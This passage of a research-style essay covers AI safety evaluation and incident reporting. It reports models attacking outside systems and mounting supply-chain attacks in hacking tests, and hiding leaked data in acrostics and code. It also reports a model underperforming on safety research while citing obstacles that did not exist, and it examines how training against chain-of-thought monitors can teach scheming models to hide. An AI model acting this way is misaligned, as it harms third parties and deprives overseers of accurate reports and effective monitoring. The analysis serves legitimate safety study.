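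The awareness that Astra wrote down probably can't explain the gap between 0.17% and 36%. If it recognised half of the research runs and behaved perfectly in those, its rate in the other half would still be only 0.34%. To produce the whole gap, Astra would have had to recognise nearly all the runs, usually without writing that down. Apollo's caution makes sense if silent recognition is common, which is hard to check by reading the reasoning.

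Training can produce evaluation awareness even if nobody intends it. Redwood points out that a developer who trains a model on planted temptations may teach it to recognise them, especially if the same process generates the training examples and the tests. The model would then resist temptation in tests without necessarily resisting it elsewhere.

### When the tests cover too little

A model may also behave well in the situations its developer tests and badly in others, whether or not it detects that it is being tested. Two tests of Astra's behaviour during hacking exercises gave opposite impressions.

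OpenAI took very difficult exercises and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby systems that the model had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on these systems in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra never did. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, but had not built training tasks to resemble this test, so the result is some evidence that Astra had learned a lesson that applies beyond its training tasks.

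AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples. Some of the attacks were supply-chain attacks, which insert malicious code into software that other people use. Astra sometimes invented identities and made useful contributions to a project to win its developers' trust.

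Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports a comparison with Sol that AISI published later. The table shows this comparison beside the results from OpenAI's card, including those from two tests that OpenAI built after Astra's training finished.

| Misbehaviour measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the planted systems (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a refusal by a safety reviewer (OpenAI) | 5% | 0% |
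| Looked for a way around a warning or block (OpenAI) | 64% | 19% |
| Completed a simulated supply-chain attack on outside targets (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

If OpenAI had relied only on its own three tests, it could have concluded that Astra was generally better than Sol at staying within limits. AISI's result contradicts that, but some of the difference between 6.3% and 29.2% may be due to skill, because a more capable model completes more of the attacks it attempts. The behaviour also depended heavily on the instructions. Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 samples when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly.

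Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in it. If it attacks only when it correctly identifies a simulation in which nobody can be hurt, the result is less worrying. Evaluation awareness would then have raised the measured rate of misbehaviour, which is the opposite of the concern about o3. But AISI notes that models from other developers have wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before causing real security incidents, so a model's belief that its environment is simulated offers little protection.

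These results show that a rate of zero on one test can coexist with a high rate on another that seems quite similar, and OpenAI cautions that its zero provides limited evidence about other tasks. The results don't establish that training removed the misbehaviour from some situations and left it in others. To show that, researchers would have to run both kinds of test on the same model before and after training.

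### Why Astra's reasoning became less informative

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged on the day of Astra's release that the model was harder to monitor than Sol. In the tests behind this statement, Astra performed a task and a second model answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The second model saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and output, or all of these.

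When it could see only the reasoning, the second model did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. According to OpenAI, this was mostly because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. The gap narrowed at longer lengths but remained in two sets of tasks. In one, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the justification in its reasoning seemed independent of that opinion.

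When only their actions were visible, Astra was easier to judge than Sol, partly because it was clumsier. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra usually hid them in conspicuous blocks of code, while Sol used acrostics and picture captions. However, Astra was generally harder to monitor when everything was visible.

Astra can also alter its reasoning on request. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about something else, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly. In an earlier article, OpenAI had said it was reassuring that models had poor control over their reasoning,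 because a model that can't shape its reasoning can't easily use it to mislead.

OpenAI has not identified the cause. It is fairly confident that graders did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, which would rule out another accident of the kind described above. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, along with its ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the tasks Astra can manage this way may have become about ten times longer. A model that needs written reasoning less could write less of it, even if no reward ever depended on that reasoning. This explanation fits the short and empty chains of thought, but so far it rests on a correlation.

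Astra's design may also explain its greater control over its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which, broadly, pass information through the same part of the model several times before it writes the next token. In January, the Frontier Model Forum had advised developers to prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of thought. OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes in design do not explain Astra's greater control. Several of the experts who spoke to Fortune were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

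The loss of monitorability makes one of OpenAI's favourable results harder to interpret. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with each model and used a detector that judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought. It flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. If the share of serious misbehaviour it caught was less than 47% as large for Astra as for Sol, Astra seriously misbehaved more often despite having fewer flags. OpenAI's other tests make this less likely, since several counted actions and Astra did better on those too.

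Detectors with access to everything still work much better than those with access only to the reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly sabotage the company's systems, Astra almost never evaded a sensitive detector with full access. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so harmful tasks that require long reasoning should remain easier to catch than those that require little.

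The trend continued in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as reporting that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

OpenAI has also described misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra that its detectors did not flag, in an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers noticed that during safety research, Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles. They then gave it matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. Astra met about 10% of the hidden criteria when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as work on making models more capable. In most of the original sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to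 do worse.

Marcus Williams, who commented on the findings, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that Astra found the tasks suspicious but did not want to refuse openly. When the researchers added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by half, which fits reluctance better than a plan to sabotage safety research.

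## Should a warning signal be used to train a model or only to test it?

When researchers find that a model does worse at safety research than at other work, as GPT-6 Astra did, its developer can train the model until the gap disappears. Alternatively, the developer can keep the test out of training and refuse to release any model that fails it. Training may solve the problem, but it may also teach the model to pass the test while the problem remains, and the developer would then have no test that reveals it.

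### The case for never training on the signal

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers may train a model on its final output, but never on the method that produced it or on what they find by inspecting that method, for example with a detector that reads the chain of thought. Otherwise the model learns to defeat the inspection, and developers can no longer tell what it is doing when they most need to know.

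Mowshowitz's main evidence is OpenAI's 2025 experiment with a detector that penalised signs of cheating in a model's reasoning. At first the penalty worked. The model became more capable and cheated no more than a model trained without the detector. With further training, it learned to cheat while writing harmless-looking reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks this happened because fooling the detector earns the most reward but is harder to learn than not cheating, so the model finds it later. A developer who checked only the early results would have concluded that the method was safe.

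The experiment may have made hiding unusually easy. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay that defends some training of this kind (CoT stands for chain of thought), reports an objection by Josh Levy. OpenAI's detector checked the model's reasoning but not its code or other actions, because the researchers wanted to study pressure on the reasoning alone. The model could avoid detection by changing what it wrote about the cheating. If the detector had also checked the code, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheating in both places.

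Mowshowitz also worries about indirect pressure. Suppose a detector reveals that a model is exploiting a loophole in its tasks, and engineers close it. The only loopholes that can still earn the model rewards are those the detector missed. OpenAI raised the same possibility but had found no evidence that it happens. Mowshowitz thinks any use of a detector's findings that affects any model applies some pressure, so developers should use them sparingly. Taken literally, this would include rejecting a finished model because it failed a test.

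### Rejecting the models that fail

Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, thinks that rejecting models that fail a test is very different from training models to pass it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises his example. A developer has a list of training methods, and only 10% of the models these methods produce are aligned, meaning that they behave as the developer intends. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The developer trains a model with one method and tests it. If the model fails, the developer discards it and tries another method.

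Of every 100 models trained this way, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. In general,

$$P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f}$$

where $a$ is the share of models that are aligned, $t$ is the share of aligned models that pass, and $f$ is the share of misaligned models that pass.

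Suppose the developer penalises models during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes the test is easy to get around, so a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass. Training may then make that change without removing the misalignment. In the table, $a$ stays at 10% and $t$ at 90%.

| Share of misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Average number of models trained to get one that passes |
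|---|---|---|
| 10% (the test plays no part in training) | 50% | 5.6 |
| 50% | 17% | 1.9 |
| 90% (misaligned models pass as easily as aligned ones) | 10% | 1.1 |

The last column shows why a developer might prefer to train with the signal. A developer that only rejects models that fail the test has to train between five and six models for each one it can release, which would be extremely expensive for a leading model.

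Training might also make more models aligned, which the table leaves out. If training made the test useless, it would have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to 50% to match the result of rejecting models that fail. If half of misaligned models passed, an increase to about 36% would be enough. Either increase is possible, since training with Cundy and Gleave's lie detector produced mostly honest models under some conditions and mostly liars under others. MacDermott's example shows what a developer loses if training changes only the test result, but not how often that happens.

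### What can go wrong with rejection

The 50% figure assumes that each method has an independent 10% chance of working. Suppose instead that either all the methods work or none do, with a 10% chance that they all work. If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first model fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out, and the second model's chance of being aligned is back to 10%. A developer who keeps trying methods until a model passes will end up with an aligned model only 10% of the time, because some model will eventually pass even if none of the methods works.

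The truth probably lies between these cases, because developers tend to use similar data and learn from one another. A developer who releases the sixth model after five failures should therefore trust it less than if it had been the first, even though the test result is the same.

Developers also keep whatever seemed to help last time and adjust it until the scores improve, so they gradually find methods that are good at passing the test. This is overfitting, a familiar problem with ordinary test data in machine learning. It should do less damage than training directly on the test, because a pass or a fail provides at most one bit of information about each finished model, whereas reinforcement learning can use the scores of thousands of answers. Beren Millidge, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, suggests correcting for it by examining a model more strictly the more rounds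 of adjustment it has been through.

If aligned models are rare and the test is weak, rejecting the models that fail achieves very little. For example, if 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Passing five such tests would raise that chance to about 24%, but only if each test made its mistakes independently of the others.

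Another objection is that no test is completely separate from training. Models learn from text in which people describe honest behaviour, and later from raters who prefer answers that seem honest. A misaligned model may therefore pass a test that its developer never used in training, which would make $f$ high from the start. This weakens the case for treating a test as independent of training, but training on the test could still do harm by raising $f$ further.

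In its 2025 experiment, OpenAI also used the detector after training to discard suspicious answers, and described the results as mixed. This is weak evidence about MacDermott's proposal, because choosing among the answers of one model that has already learned to cheat is a different problem from choosing among separately trained models.

### When training could be worth the risk

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* asks how much good the training would have to do. It divides the models that a developer might end up with into aligned models, weak schemers and strong schemers. Both kinds of schemer are misaligned and deceptive, but the detector catches only the weak ones. Call the three probabilities $p_A$, $p_W$ and $p_S$. If training removes the weak schemers and does nothing else, the chance of a strong schemer becomes

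$$\frac{p_S}{p_A + p_S}$$

which is higher than before. Suppose 60% of models would be aligned, 30% weak schemers and 10% strong schemers. After training, about 86% would be aligned and 14% would be strong schemers. The developer is more likely to have a good model and also more likely to have a dangerous one that it cannot detect.

Training on the detector's findings might also teach honesty more broadly. Let $R$ be the factor by which it multiplies the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. The chance of a strong schemer then falls only if

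$$R > 1 + \frac{p_W}{p_A}$$

In the example, $R$ has to exceed 1.5. If only 10% of models were weak schemers and 80% were aligned, it would have to exceed only 1.125. So the more often separately trained models show detectable scheming, the more cautious the developer should be about training it away, because more models could learn to hide it. Most people would expect the opposite, since more examples should make the training more effective.

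One comment on the essay points out that rejecting the weak schemers and starting again has the same effect as training with $R$ equal to 1. MacDermott's method would therefore also raise the share of strong schemers from 10% to 14% in this example. The method avoids teaching models to hide, but the misaligned models that get through will be those the test cannot catch.

Nobody knows how to measure $R$ reliably. The essay's example ends with a decision not to train, because there is little evidence that training would generalise well enough. The essay also allows for exceptions, such as when a developer is about to hand important work to a model it cannot supervise. Even a weak schemer could then do great harm, so a better chance of an aligned model might justify the greater chance of a strong schemer.

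*Should you train against the monitor?* argues that developers should protect their detectors if safety comes mainly from watching models, but have less to lose by training on them if it comes mainly from models being aligned. Its author expects safety to depend more on alignment as AI advances, and estimates, without much confidence, about a 35% chance that a developer with only one model to deploy should train it against the detector.

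### Training on some signals and keeping others back

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is more favourable to training. It starts with the argument of Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of models, that all alignment training already relies on imperfect signals. For example, raters reward answers that look good, whether or not they are good. Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow training on answers but forbid it on internal activity, so he thinks researchers should test what each kind of training does. The essay tentatively concludes that developers should train on some signals, perhaps many, if the signals are strong and differ enough that a model cannot easily fool them all.

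In one experiment it cites, Anthropic researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors, flaws that let an attacker in, in the code it wrote. When the training penalised only backdoors that a detector found in the finished code, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler ones. When the training instead used only a second detector, which read both the reasoning and the code, the model used its reasoning to persuade that detector that the backdoor was harmless. With both detectors in use, the model could no longer use its reasoning to hide backdoors better without alerting the second detector.

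This supports combining detectors, but the conclusion depends on Sonnet 3.7 having failed to find a way around them. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable and might find one. The essay also cites Cundy and Gleave's conditions for producing honest models: an accurate detector, a strong KL penalty, or training on fixed examples.

The behaviour a signal rewards may matter as much as the signal's accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues, whose findings the essay quotes, divide rewards for reasoning into those that agree with the reward for the output, conflict with it or have no bearing on it. In their experiments, conflicting rewards made the reasoning less informative. If a task rewards a model for cheating while a detector penalises any mention of cheating, the model scores highest by cheating without mentioning it. Rewarding clear writing does not necessarily create the same conflict.

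The essay also recommends alternatives to a simple penalty. Engineers can fix the task that rewarded cheating, or leave the flagged answers out of training. They can also have another model describe the misbehaviour, turn the description into a general principle and train the model to reason about that principle. According to the essay, this should generalise better than punishing each case, but it doesn't include a direct comparison.

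A developer that trains on some detectors needs held-out detectors, whose results never feed back into training, to tell whether the model has improved or learned to hide. Bronson Schoen considers this the central issue, in a comment quoted in the essay. A developer that trains on a model's answers can still look for trouble in the chain of thought and, if that fails, in the internal activity. But if the developer trains on the internal activity and the warnings stop, it may have nowhere else to look.

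The essay agrees that held-out detectors are very important, but suggests that with enough variety a developer might be able to train on all its detectors at once. Commenters strongly disagreed, and they seem right, because a developer would need a held-out detector to check the claim that a model is more likely to be honest than good at hiding.

### Do different detectors miss the same things?

A detector kept out of training can still become much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the detectors used in training. Suppose two detectors each catch 80 of every 100 lies, and training against the first leaves only the 20 lies it misses. If their mistakes are independent, the second detector will catch 16 of those 20, or 80%, as before. But if it also misses 15 of them, it will catch only five, or 25%.

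Wong and colleagues' four AI judges seem to have had this problem, since the three held-out judges lost about three-quarters as much accuracy as the judge used in training. All four were language models, so they could well have been open to similar tricks. A probe of the model's internal activity might have lost less accuracy, or more.

In the discussion that followed *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a reader proposed an experiment to measure this. Researchers would take several methods for detecting misalignment, train a model against one of them, and measure how much less often the model misbehaves and how much worse the other methods become at detecting the remaining misbehaviour. If misbehaviour fell and the other methods still worked, a developer could train on that signal with some confidence. If misbehaviour stayed the same and every method got worse, training would have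 damaged even the detectors the developer had held back.

The reader suggested using what appears to be *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with known faults. It includes versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Because researchers know which behaviour each model has, they could tell whether the proposed experiment had removed it or only hidden it better. The models were also trained not to admit their behaviour when asked, which made them confess less often on 50 prompts not used in the training. But that training was meant to conceal the behaviour, whereas the proposed experiment would try to remove it.

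No one seems to have published the full experiment. Wehner and Fritz came fairly close in their work on toxic answers, since they tested held-out probes as well as training probes. They used a text classifier, one probe or ten probes to choose the answers the model learned from. In the table, an accuracy score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What chose the training answers | Toxic answers after training (23% before) | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | New probes fitted after training |
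|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | — | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Held-out probes worked well after training with probes, which is encouraging. They worked less well after training with the text classifier, so a detector can lose accuracy even when the training signal came from a quite different kind of detector. But these differences, like the drop in toxic answers, could be due to chance.

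These held-out probes were also the same kind of classifier as the probes used in training, and both sets learned from labels supplied by the same text classifier, though on different examples. That text classifier also determined the final count of toxic answers. If it overlooked a certain kind of insult, the final count would have missed it, and the probes would probably have learned to overlook it too. The proposed experiment would need methods with less in common, such as a probe, a reader of the chain of thought and an investigator who questions the model.

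Researchers also disagree about whether to update a detector during training. Nanda prefers to keep a probe fixed and fit a new one after training, because he fears that constantly updating the probe could leave the model with internal activity that no probe can read. New probes still worked after constant updates in results from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, which is evidence against this, but only for fairly small models and a few kinds of misbehaviour.

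A commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* doubts that developers yet have enough independent detectors to measure any of this, and recommends keeping them all as far from training as possible. The author replies that this isn't always practical. If a model often misbehaves in the same minor way, developers learn little from seeing it again, and removing the behavior may make the model safer to use for research.

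### What developers say they do

Developers' stated policies are closest to Mowshowitz's rule, at least for the chain of thought. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers publish tests of how informative a model's reasoning is and avoid training that makes the reasoning look nice. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning, but says in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it still aims to avoid this and is improving its procedures.

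On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines for the evidence developers should have to produce before they continue training a leading model with reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see the chain of thought. This is a recommendation, so OpenAI's own graders may not all work this way yet.

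The same guidelines recommend penalising models that try to exploit their test environments. This fits Mowshowitz's rule as long as the graders judge a model's actions and not its reasoning. The guidelines also call for live monitoring that can pause a training run automatically. If engineers then changed the training before restarting it, the detector would have influenced the model, though much less directly than a penalty would.

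Training can still shape a model's reasoning when graders don't see it. In deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI has used to teach safety rules, a model first learns to imitate examples of reasoning about the rules and is then rewarded for its answers. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* notes that the first stage trains directly on the reasoning, although the judge in the second stage does not see it, at least in the original version. The essay calls this probably safe because the reasoning and the answers in the examples are consistent with each other. Schoen objects that OpenAI adopted the method without showing that it leaves the reasoning informative. He thinks developers should have to show this first, rather than assume a method is harmless until somebody proves otherwise.

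OpenAI also rejects or at least delays models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that OpenAI checks how easy its models are to monitor, both during training and before deployment, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Whether such a decision counts as selection in MacDermott's sense depends on what the developer does next. The test should keep most of its value if the developer discards the model and trains another by a different method, but a developer that trains the same model until it passes is using the test for training.

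Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training gave models an incentive to undermine their developers, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

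## Can AI developers and their teams distort their own incident counts?

Outside assessors can check part of an AI company's record, but the company usually decides what goes into it. The longest-running public example comes from self-driving cars. In September 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began letting companies test these cars on public roads with a human driver ready to take over. According to *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021), the companies had to report every collision and every disengagement, meaning each time a human or the system ended automated driving. The DMV published the reports every year.

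### Who decided what counted

The California DMV's definition, quoted in *Developing IncidentUI* (2023), covered cases where the technology failed or where safety required the test driver to take control immediately. The company itself judged whether safety had required it. The DMV later described the rule more broadly. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules that replaced it, the DMV described the old rule as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". If a driver took over 100 times in a month, 20 times because of a fault or a danger and 80 times out of caution or courtesy, the company could report 20 or 100 depending on which description it followed.

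Apple's figures show how much the choice of which disengagements to report could affect the count. Between April 2017 and June 2018, its cars drove 24,604 miles with 40,198 takeovers by drivers and 36,359 disengagements by the software, together about three per mile, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019). From July 2018, Apple reported only "important disengagements", those that might have led to an accident or a traffic violation. It reported 28 in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. The rate fell more than 6,000-fold, and nearly all of that drop must have come from the new definition.

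Apple openly explained the change in its filing, and the narrower count may well have been more useful. But Fortune (2021) gives Apple's figure for 2019 as one disengagement every 118 miles. Either the cars did 17 times worse than in late 2018, or they drove in harder conditions, or Apple had changed what it counted again. The figure improved to one every 145 miles in 2020. The difference could easily be chance, since there were only 64 disengagements in 2019 and 130 in 2020, though Fortune took it as a sign of better technology.

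Outsiders could seldom check a company's judgement from its report. According to Fortune (2017), the reports ranged from two pages to more than 34, and some gave only a total and a sentence or two of explanation. Reports from 2022 and 2023 were not much better. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) found that human drivers had initiated 86% of disengagements in those years, sometimes as a precaution, and that only 4% of reports described the event distinctively. The count therefore depended mostly on when drivers chose to intervene, and the reports gave little information about why.

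### Companies advertised the number and also rejected it

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the DMV did not intend the reports as a comparison between companies. The press compared them anyway. The Robot Report ranked Waymo first for 2020 with 29,944.69 miles per disengagement and Cruise second with 28,520.34. From the mileage it gives, Waymo had about 21 disengagements and Cruise about 27, so two more at Waymo would have reversed the order. With counts this small, the decimals are meaningless, as they are in most companies' injury rates.

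Companies cited their disengagement figures when it suited them. Waymo (2019) announced that its disengagement rate had halved in 2018 and said this showed its cars were getting better at handling a wide variety of situations. The number of disengagements had risen from about 63 to about 110, because the cars drove more than three times as far. A year later Waymo said the metric gave no relevant insight into its cars' capabilities, according to Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020). Kyle Vogt, a founder of Cruise, had called the disengagement reports "woefully inadequate" for most uses outside the DMV. Yet a statement in the Detroit News, apparently from Cruise, celebrated "zero reportable disengagements" in the last three months of 2020.

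The objections were sound, though they look opportunistic. Waymo had also said in its 2019 announcement that disengagements were good when a car entered new territory, because they exposed problems engineers could fix. A company that took this seriously would send its cars where they were likely to fail, and its published disengagement rate would get worse.

### Easier roads and slower drivers

A self-driving car company can reduce its disengagement rate without improving the car. Suppose a human driver has to take over once every 1,000 miles in a city centre and once every 50,000 miles in a quiet suburb. If the company splits its test miles equally between the two, it will average one takeover every 1,960 miles. If it drives only a tenth of its test miles in the centre, the average becomes one every 8,470 miles. Its engineers will also see fewer of the situations the car handles badly.

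Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* quotes Vogt as saying that companies limit disengagements by choosing demonstration routes carefully, avoiding areas with cyclists and pedestrians, and restricting what the car will attempt. He named no company and had an interest in criticising competitors, so this is only an informed accusation. A lawyer writing in Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation* agreed that the metric gave companies a reason to avoid difficult conditions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the public data did not include the type of road, and that the point at which a system hands over control could change from year to year, so the data could not settle whether Vogt was right.

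A more dangerous way to improve the disengagement rate is for drivers to intervene less. Unlike a worker who conceals a sprain that has already happened, a test driver who leaves the car in control to protect the figures may cause a crash that taking over would have prevented. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that treating disengagements per mile as a safety indicator creates incentives to improve the rate instead of safety. The 4brad blog post *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* argues that companies should tell drivers to take over if anything seems at all frightening, and that a good metric would not penalise them for it.

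None of this shows that any driver held back from taking over because of the published rate. Finding out would require the instructions that companies gave their drivers, or recordings of late takeovers.

Crashes are harder to leave out than takeovers, but crash counts have similar problems. US federal rules require companies to report certain crashes, and Lin and colleagues list several reasons not to rank companies by the totals. Companies differ in how much they learn about a crash, several reports can describe the same one, and the database has no mileage to divide by. A company whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes because it learns about more of them. Waymo's own researchers had the company's mileage, so they could compare its crash rate over 7.14 million miles with that of human drivers. Their position inside the company makes the comparison more informative but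 less independent.

### What California requires now

California abolished disengagement reports in new rules finalised on 28 April 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV said the reports did not provide meaningful safety insights, agreeing with the industry, which had argued that many disengagements are routine. The companies had an obvious interest in dropping a figure that embarrassed them, but independent researchers had been making much the same complaint for years.

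The table shows what companies that test driverless cars must report instead. The new duties began 120 days after the rules took effect.

| What companies report | When it counts | Who can tell whether it happened |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, in cars with a test driver | The driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Mainly the company |
| Immobilisations, in cars without a driver | The car stops and somebody has to move it or get it going again | The company, and often police or passers-by |
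| Hard braking, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second | Anyone with the car's data |
| Distance driven in autonomous mode | Every month | The company |

The monthly mileage supplies a denominator, standard templates should end the two-page reports, and a company with no failures must say so. But the company still decides whether an event counts as a failure. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving, including when its performance is degraded. If a car misjudges a cyclist's speed while every component works as designed, and the driver brakes, a strict reader would call that degraded performance, but a lenient one could decide that nothing had malfunctioned and the driver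 was being careful. The company would then not report the event.

The DMV can ask for sensor data and camera footage from the 30 seconds before a failure, so it can challenge a misleading description. A company's omissions are much harder to challenge, because the DMV has no report to ask about.

The braking rule needs almost no judgement, but it has a sharp cutoff like the nuclear regulator's 72 hours. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) stops in 40 metres if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Braking at 4.9 adds less than a metre, and the event no longer counts. If engineers capped the braking to keep events out of the count, an auditor could not tell from the reports, which contain nothing below the threshold, but would see an unusual number of stops just under 5 in the complete logs.

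### What developers of general-purpose AI must report

Developers of chatbots and AI agents have had reporting duties for a much shorter time. The table lists the deadlines in the laws as enacted and in the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the European law.

| Law | In force | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
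| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Under the code, the developer learns that its model was involved |

In December 2026, therefore, New York's deadline does not yet bind anyone.

All three reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns or decides something, not from when the event happens. A company that takes two months to notice an incident and reports it the next day has met its deadline. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will discover more incidents and must report each one. Unless companies are also required to look for incidents, the deadlines slightly favour those that look less.

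The definitions also leave out most near misses. California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth, which is closer to a near miss, applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

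The developer is the first to judge whether an event meets each part of that definition. Engineers may disagree about whether a model deceived them or made a mistake, and whether a test was designed to provoke the behaviour or did so by accident. They also have to decide whether one episode materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. An agent that broke into a stranger's computer system and did no damage could easily fall outside all four categories. The EU's definition of a serious incident also centres on harm, including serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, although the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches.

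A developer can therefore comply fully and still have many incidents that no regulator has counted. As with recordable injuries, a low total may reflect how incidents are defined more than how much risk there is.

### Late discovery and late disclosure

Three incidents in 2026 took months to become known outside the companies involved. In June, an OpenAI agent was active on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had caused breaches during tests, the earliest in April. In September, Google confirmed an incident from May after the press reported it.

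At OpenAI, discovery took between one and three months, and disclosure took another 10 to 40 days. Most of the delay was therefore probably a failure to notice, which calls for better monitoring. A shorter legal deadline could only have reduced the time from discovery to disclosure. For Anthropic and Google, only the total delay is known, at least 13 weeks in each case. The dates don't show when each company found out, so it is unclear how much of that delay was late discovery.

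A delay after discovery doesn't prove suppression. A company may need time to work out what an agent did, warn whoever was affected or fix the vulnerability before others exploit it. Google's confirmation followed press reports, so it is reasonable to ask whether the company would otherwise have spoken in September. But the order of events doesn't show whether it would have, or whether it had already told anyone privately.

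Delays in finding incidents distort a count even when nobody intends to mislead. Suppose a company has 10 incidents every quarter and finds four of them in the same quarter and six in the next. At the end of the year, its record will show 10, 10, 10 and 4, as if safety had improved. The last figure will rise to 10 by spring, but a manager who reports to the board in January has only the 4. If the company later improves its monitoring and finds all 10 within the quarter, the latest figure in the manager's report will jump from 4 to 10, although the company has no more incidents than before.

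### Pay and launch decisions

How much distortion to expect depends partly on what the count is used for. For driverless cars, it can affect whether a company is allowed to expand. A company in California that wants to change the conditions of its driverless testing permit, for example to drive in new areas, must report its system failures, crashes and hard-braking events from the previous year. The DMV considers these alongside the company's broader case for safety. The people who classify a doubtful takeover may therefore know that the total will be part of an application.

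Developers of general-purpose models also make launches depend on safety results, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. This gives a team that wants to launch a reason to fix the model, but also a reason to argue that a failed test was badly designed or that an incident during testing was a fault in the test environment. Such arguments are sometimes correct, which makes them hard to police. The Dallas managers similarly searched for a sensor that showed an adequate gap, but an AI team may also have built the test it is disputing.

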